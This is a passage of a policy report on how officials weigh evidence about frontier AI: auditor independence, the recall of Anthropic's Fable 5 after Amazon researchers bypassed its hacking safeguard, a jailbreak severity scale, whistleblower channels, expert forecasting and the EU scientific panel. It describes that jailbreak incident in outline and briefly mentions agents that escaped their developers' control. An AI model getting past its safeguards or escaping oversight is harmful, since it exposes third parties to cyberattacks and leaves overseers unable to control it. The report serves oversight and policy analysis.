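| Developer chooses and pays | It can hire a lenient auditor and drop a critical one | Developer pays the fees | Short; work can start once both sides agree |
| Developer invites, donors pay | No fees at stake, but the developer still controls access | Donors pay; the developer may supply computing credits | Short to start, but recent reviews took one to three months or more |
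| State licenses, developer pays | Auditors want repeat business but could lose their licence | Developer pays the fees; the state pays for oversight | Long to set up, then more predictable |
| Federally funded research centre | No developer money, but dependence on government sponsors | Taxpayers pay | An extra step before each decision |

Letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators is quick and costs taxpayers nothing, but similar arrangements have failed badly in financial auditing. Anderljung and colleagues cite Enron, the US energy company whose auditors failed to uncover its fraud, partly because they lacked independence from its managers. In AI, even an unpaid evaluator may soften its findings because it wants to be invited back. METR acknowledged that some of its judgement calls in drafting its OpenAI report were affected by knowing that the report might discourage companies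 from inviting outsiders in future, though it stood by its conclusions.

The draft Great American AI Act would have the US government license evaluators. Licensing would let officials set minimum standards and remove auditors who don't meet them. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. But a licensed auditor still has a reason to please a client that can replace it next year. Strict licensing could also exclude small groups with unusual methods, which may be the ones that find unexpected problems.

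It would help if developers paid into a common fund and officials assigned auditors from a licensed list. The cost should be manageable. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days at OpenAI. At that rate, eight working weeks of computing would cost about $2.7 million, or 1.3% of the cost of a $200 million model. Salaries would be extra. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than funding them, especially once Illinois and other states require outside audits.

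The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, objects that under the 2026 order the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, the Department of Defense would appoint the centres as outside assessors, but federal agencies would still make the final decision.

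The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They also have secure buildings and technical staff, which would limit the cost. Liu lists their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but these are also a conflict of interest. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so a centre that the department funds would be checking one of the department's own agencies. Time could also be a problem, because the order lets the government ask for at most 30 days of access before the first outside partners get a model. If an assessor needed ten of those days, the agencies would have a third less time for their own work.

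Research centres look like the best choice for classified cyber tests, because few other outsiders could see the evidence. Licensed auditors assigned by officials would be better for safety claims that the public also needs to trust, since they could publish more. Governments would still need voluntary access after an incident, when waiting for a formal appointment could take weeks.

### How outside evidence fails officials

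Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal enough for firm conclusions. Epoch AI's benchmarking, for example, did not show the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's internal data. Officials should check whether a report states the model version, the safeguards in place and the internal material that the evaluator saw. If it omits these, they should assume that the evaluator's access was limited.

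Results also arrive late. In March, METR (2026) published its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, a month after the report came out. Its review of the risk from Anthropic's July 15 models came out on November 5, almost four months later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express. The review could still improve the next report, but it was too late to affect decisions about the July models. The Decoder reports that METR has suggested narrower initial investigations, which could establish the basic facts sooner. An official with a deadline could ask for one of these first and the full review later.

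Confidentiality terms can hide findings altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's internal report and was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic made no redactions. But readers can't tell from published reviews how a company uses its veto, because any critical reviews it blocked would be missing. If developers had to register each outside review when it began, officials could at least see which ones were never published.

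Redactions cause a milder version of this problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's many redactions to METR's November findings but accepted that they made the work harder to check. METR tells readers whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and officials should expect the same from every evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving some regulators the full report, so that public redactions need not keep evidence from the people making decisions.

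Developers can also refuse access or choose a friendlier evaluator. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Whether the agreement helps officials will depend on the terms each company offers. If one evaluator loses access after a critical report and its replacement finds nothing wrong, officials should ask to see the evidence from both.

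Wider access brings risks. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator's mistake can also hurt people outside the test. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, whose misconfigured setup left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic now requires partners to meet security conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A licensing scheme should include similar conditions, because even independent evaluators can be careless.

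## Handling warnings from companies, security researchers and staff

Tests and audits follow an agreed schedule, but a warning can arrive at any time, often from someone who has seen only part of the problem. In June 2026, the US government acted within about a day after Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past a safeguard on Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. The government's response led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all its users for more than two weeks.

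### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for fixing flaws in important software before attackers find them. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters to block dangerous hacking. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

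Within days, Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials, Axios reports.

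On Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company now needed government approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in any country. (US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export.) Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who was testing the connection every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

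Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Reddie describes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic began restoring public access on July 1.

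### Five accounts of one week

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has given the fullest White House account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed controls after Amodei refused.

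Anthropic describes a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws, all of which other public models could find too. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, disputes the word "jailbreak". She thinks the model did defensive work that security teams need every day. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic shared the research paper with her privately, and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

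Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another reason for the directive. One unnamed person said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

| Account | Main claim | Interest in the matter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | A serious bypass, and a company that refused to act | Must justify an unprecedented order; already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use | No public evidence that the bypass reached Mythos's special abilities |
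| Anthropic | A minor bypass, and no proper warning | Lost sales and reputation while preparing to list its shares | Ran the comparison with other models itself |
| Amazon | No public account of the finding | At least $13 billion invested in Anthropic; sells cloud services to governments | Has not explained how serious it thought the bypass was |
| Moussouris | Defensive work, not a jailbreak | Sells advice on handling software flaws; has long opposed broad controls on security tools | Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper |
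| Semafor's source | Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | Unknown | One anonymous person; Anthropic says officials never raised it in talks about the bypass |

Amazon had a lot to lose if Anthropic's business suffered, which makes it more likely that Amazon believed its own warning but doesn't make the warning more accurate about the danger. The five other companies' calls add little, because nobody has said who the companies were or whether they had their own evidence. Some may have been competitors, or may only have heard about Amazon's finding.

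The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the first warning was a call at 1 pm, which gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Phone records would probably settle this, but neither side has published any. Sacks may be right that Amodei refused, but Anthropic could not realistically have fixed the problem in 90 minutes, since the new filter took about two weeks.

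If the report about China is true, the bypass may have been only part of the reason for the directive. That would help explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, whose approved users could already use most of its hacking abilities without a bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that trust had already broken down over Anthropic's wider sharing of Mythos, including with a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Other news accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which denies any such ties. Anthropic's side says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

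### What officials knew and what came later

Officials had good reason to fear a Mythos model without safeguards. Anthropic had called these models too dangerous for general release. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* describes tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, in which the model found some flaws within hours but didn't necessarily exploit them in that time.

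Officials also knew that someone had bypassed a Fable 5 safeguard, but they don't appear to have established whether the bypass gave users any of the abilities that made Mythos frightening. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. That argument was about what the model could do without its safeguards. For the directive, officials needed to know what the bypass unlocked, which might have been all of the model's abilities or only things that GPT-5.5 would do for anyone who asked.

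The government had people who could have investigated. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that the test results had little influence on the decision. CAISI's head held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

Anthropic published its fuller comparison on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that many less capable models could find the same flaws. The company tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration, and all eight could produce it. They included its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

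This is fairly strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not unusual, though it comes from the company that most wanted that result. Dozens of security experts made a similar claim in an open letter described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris notes that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about what Amazon found.

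Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have confirmed this publicly, but the administration had stopped it from publishing assessments that month. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, gives some support from a later outside test. It reports finding no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and estimates that developing one, if one exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. The test doesn't show how strong the safeguards were on June 12, because Anthropic had strengthened them before it took place.

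The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. If the increase were half a percentage point, a company making 2,000 such requests a day would get ten more refusals a day. Moussouris complains of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding flaws while attackers carry on. She was partly right to predict that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence, and Sacks was partly right to insist that Anthropic could fix it.

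Anthropic sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that was one of the eight able to produce the exploit demonstration. So in this case the filter may have done little more than pass the work to another capable model.

### Could officials have waited?

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that a government can control a model because it materially expands what an adversary could already do, or simply because it has a sensitive capability. Hoefer takes the second reason seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and proof that the capability is new may come too late.

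The best defence of the June directive is that an attacker who learned of the bypass on Thursday could have used it by Friday, and would still have had any stolen list of software flaws after the model went offline. Officials who had just heard what Mythos could do to classified networks could reasonably have wanted to act first.

But the comparison with other models didn't have to take two weeks. By Friday night, Anthropic had done enough of it to say that GPT-5.5 could match the results in Amazon's report. Government testers could probably have run the same tasks on a few public models overnight. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company switched it off less than five hours after getting the letter. Officials could have waited for an answer and still had the option of a shutdown, which they wouldn't have had with an open-weight model.

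Suppose they thought there was a 10% chance that the bypass opened up the full abilities of Mythos, in which case each day of public access would do 100 units of damage. Suppose also that each day of shutdown does 5 units of damage, mostly through lost work. Leaving the model on then does an expected 10 units of damage a day, so it makes sense to switch it off. If a day of testing lowers the chance to 1%, the expected damage from leaving it on falls to 1 unit a day, and it makes sense to switch it back on. One day off and 17 days on would do 22 units of expected damage in all, compared with 90 for 18 days off.

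Given these numbers, urgency can justify only the first day of the 18-day shutdown. A directive that expired after 48 hours unless testers found a real capability gain would have dealt with the same danger.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that the industry needs an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. At the end of June it proposed a score, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it published details in July. Two of the score's four parts, capability gain and breadth, measure what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two measure how soon it could cause harm.

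| Part | Scores low if | Scores high if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it turned up several flaws, but probably not high |
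| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Fairly low; Moussouris describes a process with several manual steps |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work and stays confidential | Anyone can look it up | Low at first, high within days |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example if someone uses a narrow jailbreak to find a severe flaw in very widely used software, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational. Amazon's finding would be informational on Anthropic's evidence, but on Sacks's account it would score high on capability gain and could end up near the top of the scale. The scale wouldn't have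 ended the argument in June, but both sides would have known which test to run.

The technique became easier to discover because Anthropic itself outlined it in a June 12 statement, and blogs and newspapers repeated the description. This did little harm if other models could do the same work anyway, but attackers would have learned what to try if the officials had been right about the danger.

"Existing tools" means those available on the day of scoring. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have scored high, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

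This moving baseline makes sense for scoring a single finding, but it could hide a gradual loss of safety. FAR.AI's researchers spent $58 developing an attack on another company's model, Grok 4.5, that worked in every area they tested. Once one capable model is that easy to unlock, it counts as an existing tool, and jailbreaks of better-protected models get lower scores. Officials should track the baseline as well as the score.

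Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises two other problems. AI companies would own the scale used to rate their own products. A score for the jailbreak technique also leaves out what the model is connected to, and the same bypass matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. US agencies learned this from CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Federal repair deadlines once depended on it, but the civilian cyber agency CISA has replaced it with a method that also considers the circumstances.

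The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released a similar scale. It grades jailbreaks on four factors from zero to three and treats capability gain as the most important, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as useful for attacks as one without safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

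### A procedure for any warning

A fixed routine could have prevented most of what went wrong in June. The one below would work for a call from a chief executive or an email from a student.

1. **Log it.** Write down who gave the warning, when, about which models and in what words. Jassy was worried about every company's frontier models, but the directive covered only Anthropic's. With a log, somebody might have asked why.
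2. **Ask for written evidence.** The source should supply the full inputs and outputs, the model version and the number of attempts. Anthropic says that by Friday evening the government had given it only verbal evidence. A finding that passes by phone from researchers to a chief executive to a Treasury Secretary is likely to lose its caveats on the way.
3. **Reproduce it.** Government testers should repeat the bypass themselves, several times. A technique that works once in fifty attempts is a different problem from one that works nine times in ten.
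4. **Compare it with existing tools.** Testers should give the same task to older models and ordinary security software, with the same time and budget. Then they should use the bypass on a harder task that only the unguarded model can do. Weaker models may match everything in a report simply because its authors chose easy examples.
5. **Hear the developer.** Officials should share the written evidence and ask whether the company can reproduce it, what it could block that night, and how many harmless requests this would stop. They should also ask whether anyone else has used the technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched for earlier uses.
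6. **Record the source's interests.** Note what the source gains or loses if officials act, and do the same for the developer. If several companies call, ask each one whether it has its own evidence or is passing on someone else's.

Amazon's report was on its way to officials by Thursday night, and Lutnick's letter went out late on Friday afternoon. Officials had most of a day in between, which was probably enough for a rough version of all six steps, since CAISI's testers had already worked with the model. If an attack is under way, officials can ask the developer for a temporary block as soon as they have the evidence, and finish the other steps while the block is in place.

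The routine also helps keep warnings coming. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. A company may not report its next finding if it expects a private conversation with an official to shut down a business partner, and a rival with the same expectation may report too readily.

Outside researchers can struggle even to find someone to tell. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. After the June dispute, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme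 doesn't cover jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons. A researcher who finds one of those needs a government office to report it to, because publishing it could be dangerous and the developer may ignore the report.

### Warnings from staff

Suppose an engineer tells the government that their company, to meet a release date, skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Testers can't confirm this by running the model, because the claim is about what people did. The proof is in calendars, messages and test logs that belong to the company, and the engineer may break a contract by copying them. The engineer could also lose their job, and perhaps company shares worth more than their salary.

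It is also harder to get the developer's side when the warning comes from one of its engineers. If officials ask about a test skipped in a particular week, managers may work out who talked. It is safer to ask for the dates and results of every dangerous-capability test that year and check whether that one is missing. Officials should keep the engineer's name separate from the claim and let as few people as possible see both.

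California's SB 53 gives legal protection to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company what they know, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their sacking, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have sacked them anyway.

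Large developers must also have an internal channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. This could fix many problems without involving government officials, provided staff trust the channel to be anonymous.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It leaves out contractors, and employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, such as a data centre technician who notices an unreported training run. It also doesn't cover employees who warn AISI in London or a journalist. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but mainly for reports of lawbreaking, and much risky AI development is legal. A model that hacked another company without causing a catastrophe might not meet the SB 53 standard either, so an engineer would want legal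 advice before reporting it. Extending the protection to everyone who works for a developer, and to any serious loss of control, would cost the public very little.

An employee who has just been sacked may exaggerate a problem, and one with valuable shares may play it down. These motives don't establish whether a reported test took place, so the company's logs matter more to an official.

### Too many reports, and false ones

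Better channels will bring in more reports, many of them wrong, repeated or written by AI. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month, of which ten are serious, and needs four hours to try to reproduce each report, serious or not. The work would take 4,000 hours a month, or about 25 full-time staff.

A quick first check would save a lot of work. If someone spends 15 minutes on each report, looking for written evidence and a plausible capability gain, the screening takes 250 hours. Suppose it passes nine of the ten serious reports and wrongly passes 10% of the other 990. The office then has to try to reproduce the claims in 108 reports, which takes 432 hours. Four or five people could do both. But the office would miss one serious report a month, so it should let people resubmit with better evidence, and sometimes test a random sample of the rejected reports.

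Staff reports shouldn't go through the same screening, because an honest employee may have no written evidence they can safely send. There will be far fewer staff reports, so a person can talk to each source.

Grouping reports by technique saves more time. Forty reports of the same jailbreak need only one reproduction, but the number is still useful because it means the technique is easy to find. Anthropic plans to have a team watching its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and has promised to pass significant ones to the government quickly. Moussouris describes a new White House clearinghouse that will check reports of software flaws and decide which repairs come first. A similar clearinghouse could help with jailbreak reports.

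Some false reports will be deliberate. A competitor could invent a jailbreak to delay a rival's launch, or pay someone else to do so. Officials can defeat most of these attempts by requiring evidence that testers can reproduce. They can also record how often each source has been right and use that to decide which reports to open first. They should penalize only people who fake evidence. Researchers who risk a fine for an honest mistake will probably stop reporting, and the office would lose their good reports too.

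## Consulting experts and the public

Officials have to ask people about things that tests and company logs can't show, such as when open-weight models will match today's best models at hacking, or whether a small hospital can fix software flaws within hours.

Governments consult experts and the public in four main ways. A structured forecasting exercise estimates the probability that something will happen by a given date, such as a 40% chance by July 2027. A standing scientific panel keeps experts on call to interpret new findings or suggest what to ask a company. A synthesis report gathers the published research on many questions and sets out where experts agree. An open call for comment invites anyone to write in, which helps officials learn how a rule or technology affects people they would not have thought to ask.

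Governments waste time when they choose a consultation method that does not suit the question. An annual report cannot inform a decision about a model due for release next week, and public comments will not reveal whether that model can break into a computer network.

### How a forecasting exercise works

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for faster software repairs in hospitals. The decision depends partly on when criminals will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. The government could ask forecasters whether AISI will report, before July 1, 2027, that an open-weight model has completed its Zero Energy range. This is a better question than "Will open-weight models soon be dangerous?", which forecasters could still be arguing about in 2030. The organisers should also decide in advance how to resolve the question if AISI never tests an open-weight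 model.

Even professionals misreport what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that progress had been that rapid. An expert could be certain that progress would fall just short of that and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the error.

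Once the question is clear, each forecaster writes an estimate privately, so that nobody follows the most senior person. The organisers then share the estimates and the reasons for them, usually without names. One forecaster may know how far open-weight models have lagged behind in the past, and another may have heard that a leading developer will stop releasing its weights. Each forecaster then revises their estimate privately. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed an early version of this procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s.

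Finally, the organisers combine the estimates, and the method they choose can change the advice. In the earlier example of a possibly dangerous model, restricting it made sense if the chance of danger was above 6%. Suppose seven forecasters put that chance at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 15% and 50%. The organisers would advise restricting the model if they used the mean, which is 11%, but not if they used the median, which is 3%.

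| Method | Combined estimate | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 3% | Release |
| Mean | 11% | Restrict |
| Mean, with half weight for the two highest | 7.4% | Restrict |
| Mean, with quarter weight for the two highest | 5.1% | Release |

The last two rows apply if the two most worried forecasters have been less accurate in the past. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

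If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure for comparing expected losses. But one confused or dishonest person can distort it. If the highest estimate were 99% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 18%, while the median would stay at 3%. Before choosing a method, officials should ask the person who said 50% why. That forecaster may have misread the question, or may be the only one who has used the model.

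### A forecast that models overtook

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

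The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 things AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert thought this would raise the risk to 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

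Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the 13 levels by answering long questions about creating biological threats.

The 0.3% figure was therefore out of date almost immediately, by the experts' own reasoning. An official who read only the headline would have come away with a lower estimate than that reasoning implied for actual conditions.

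Officials should treat the two kinds of answer differently. Running a test shows whether a model can pass it much more reliably than asking virologists, who may never have used the latest models. The superforecasters also wrongly predicted whether a model could pass. But how much a pass raises the risk of an epidemic depends on viruses, laboratories and people who want to cause harm. Nobody can test all of that, so the experts' estimates of the risk may well be the best information available.

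The experts' estimates are still weak information, because nobody can check them against events. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, nearly 250 years would have to pass without an epidemic before the record favoured that figure over 1.5% by 20 to 1. The experts may also have raised their estimates partly because AI passing the virology test by 2026 would suggest that AI is advancing quickly in general.

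The study's estimates for safeguards are easier to use. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models were also closed and protected against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Taken literally, these measures would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year (0.85% of 100,000). A health ministry could compare this uncertain figure with the cost of screening.

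A model's score on a written test may also be weak evidence of whether it helps people in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines predictions of a randomised trial in which the research group Active Site measured how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the results, most of the forecasting study's participants slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large outbreak in 2028, which suggests that they found the trial a little less alarming than they had expected.

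The participants' estimates also moved much closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. This is more reassuring if the evidence persuaded them than if they copied each other. They thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from using AI. Forecasts like this help officials judge in advance how worried to be about a particular result.

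### What the continuing panel adds

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys on what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The largest group of experts, 97 people, worked at policy think tanks, and only 63 were computer scientists. Officials with a technical question should look at the computer scientists' answers separately.

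That survey asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. Questions like this make the panel more valuable over time, because the institute can now check which forecasters thought this was likely and give their forecasts more weight.

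The eighth survey repeated a question from summer 2025, letting panelists update an earlier answer for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It also asked when AI will reach human-level general ability and how it will perform on METR's time horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. Officials can learn a lot from how far forecasts have moved in a year, even if they don't trust the exact dates. If experts keep moving a date earlier, the current forecast may still be too late.

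In the ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly because of AI. They also forecast cybercrime losses and when a major government will restrict a model's release. The last question needs careful wording because the US directive on Fable 5 removed a model that had already been released.

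These surveys are too slow for urgent decisions. The second opened on August 18, 2025, and its results came out 12 weeks later. Summaries can also mislead. The institute's February 2026 survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound far more bullish than its full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

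### The EU's scientific panel

Experts who answer a forecasting survey gain no power over AI developers, but those on the EU's scientific panel have a little, because the panel can formally ask the AI Office to look into a model.

The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for its scientific panel on AI after an open call. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and requires them to publish their interests. The rules don't exclude people who run evaluation groups, which could gain work from stricter enforcement. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Adam Gleave, a founder of FAR.AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, among the members. They know a lot about testing frontier models, and a panel without such people would probably give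 worse advice.

The panel's main power is the qualified alert. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that members can issue one if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. A simple majority, 31 of the 60 members, must agree. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, demand changes or close the alert. If it first asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start when it receives them.

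Members may need confidential evidence to know whether an alert is justified. A member leading a task can ask the Commission to request documents from a company if a third of the panel, 20 members, agrees. The AI Office can refuse. If it gets the documents, only that member and the contributors to the task, normally two, can read them. When voting on an alert, the other 57 would have to rely on what those three are allowed to tell them.

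The regulation doesn't require the panel to record minority views. If 29 members want an alert and 31 don't, the AI Office might never learn that nearly half the panel wanted one. The panel could fix this by requiring, in its own rules of procedure, that the AI Office receive the vote count and both sides' reasons.

The panel also started late. According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the AI Office gained full powers. But applications stayed open until mid-September, and the Commission didn't announce the members until June 1, 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to send alerts.

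The scientific panel has since had some influence. On October 9 it held a special meeting about loss of control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed to the AI Office's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that specific questions went out on November 6. If the Commission opens the formal proceedings that Bloomberg expects, it can use the answers.

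However well a government questions a company, it can't get information the company doesn't have. Henna Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

### The two international bodies

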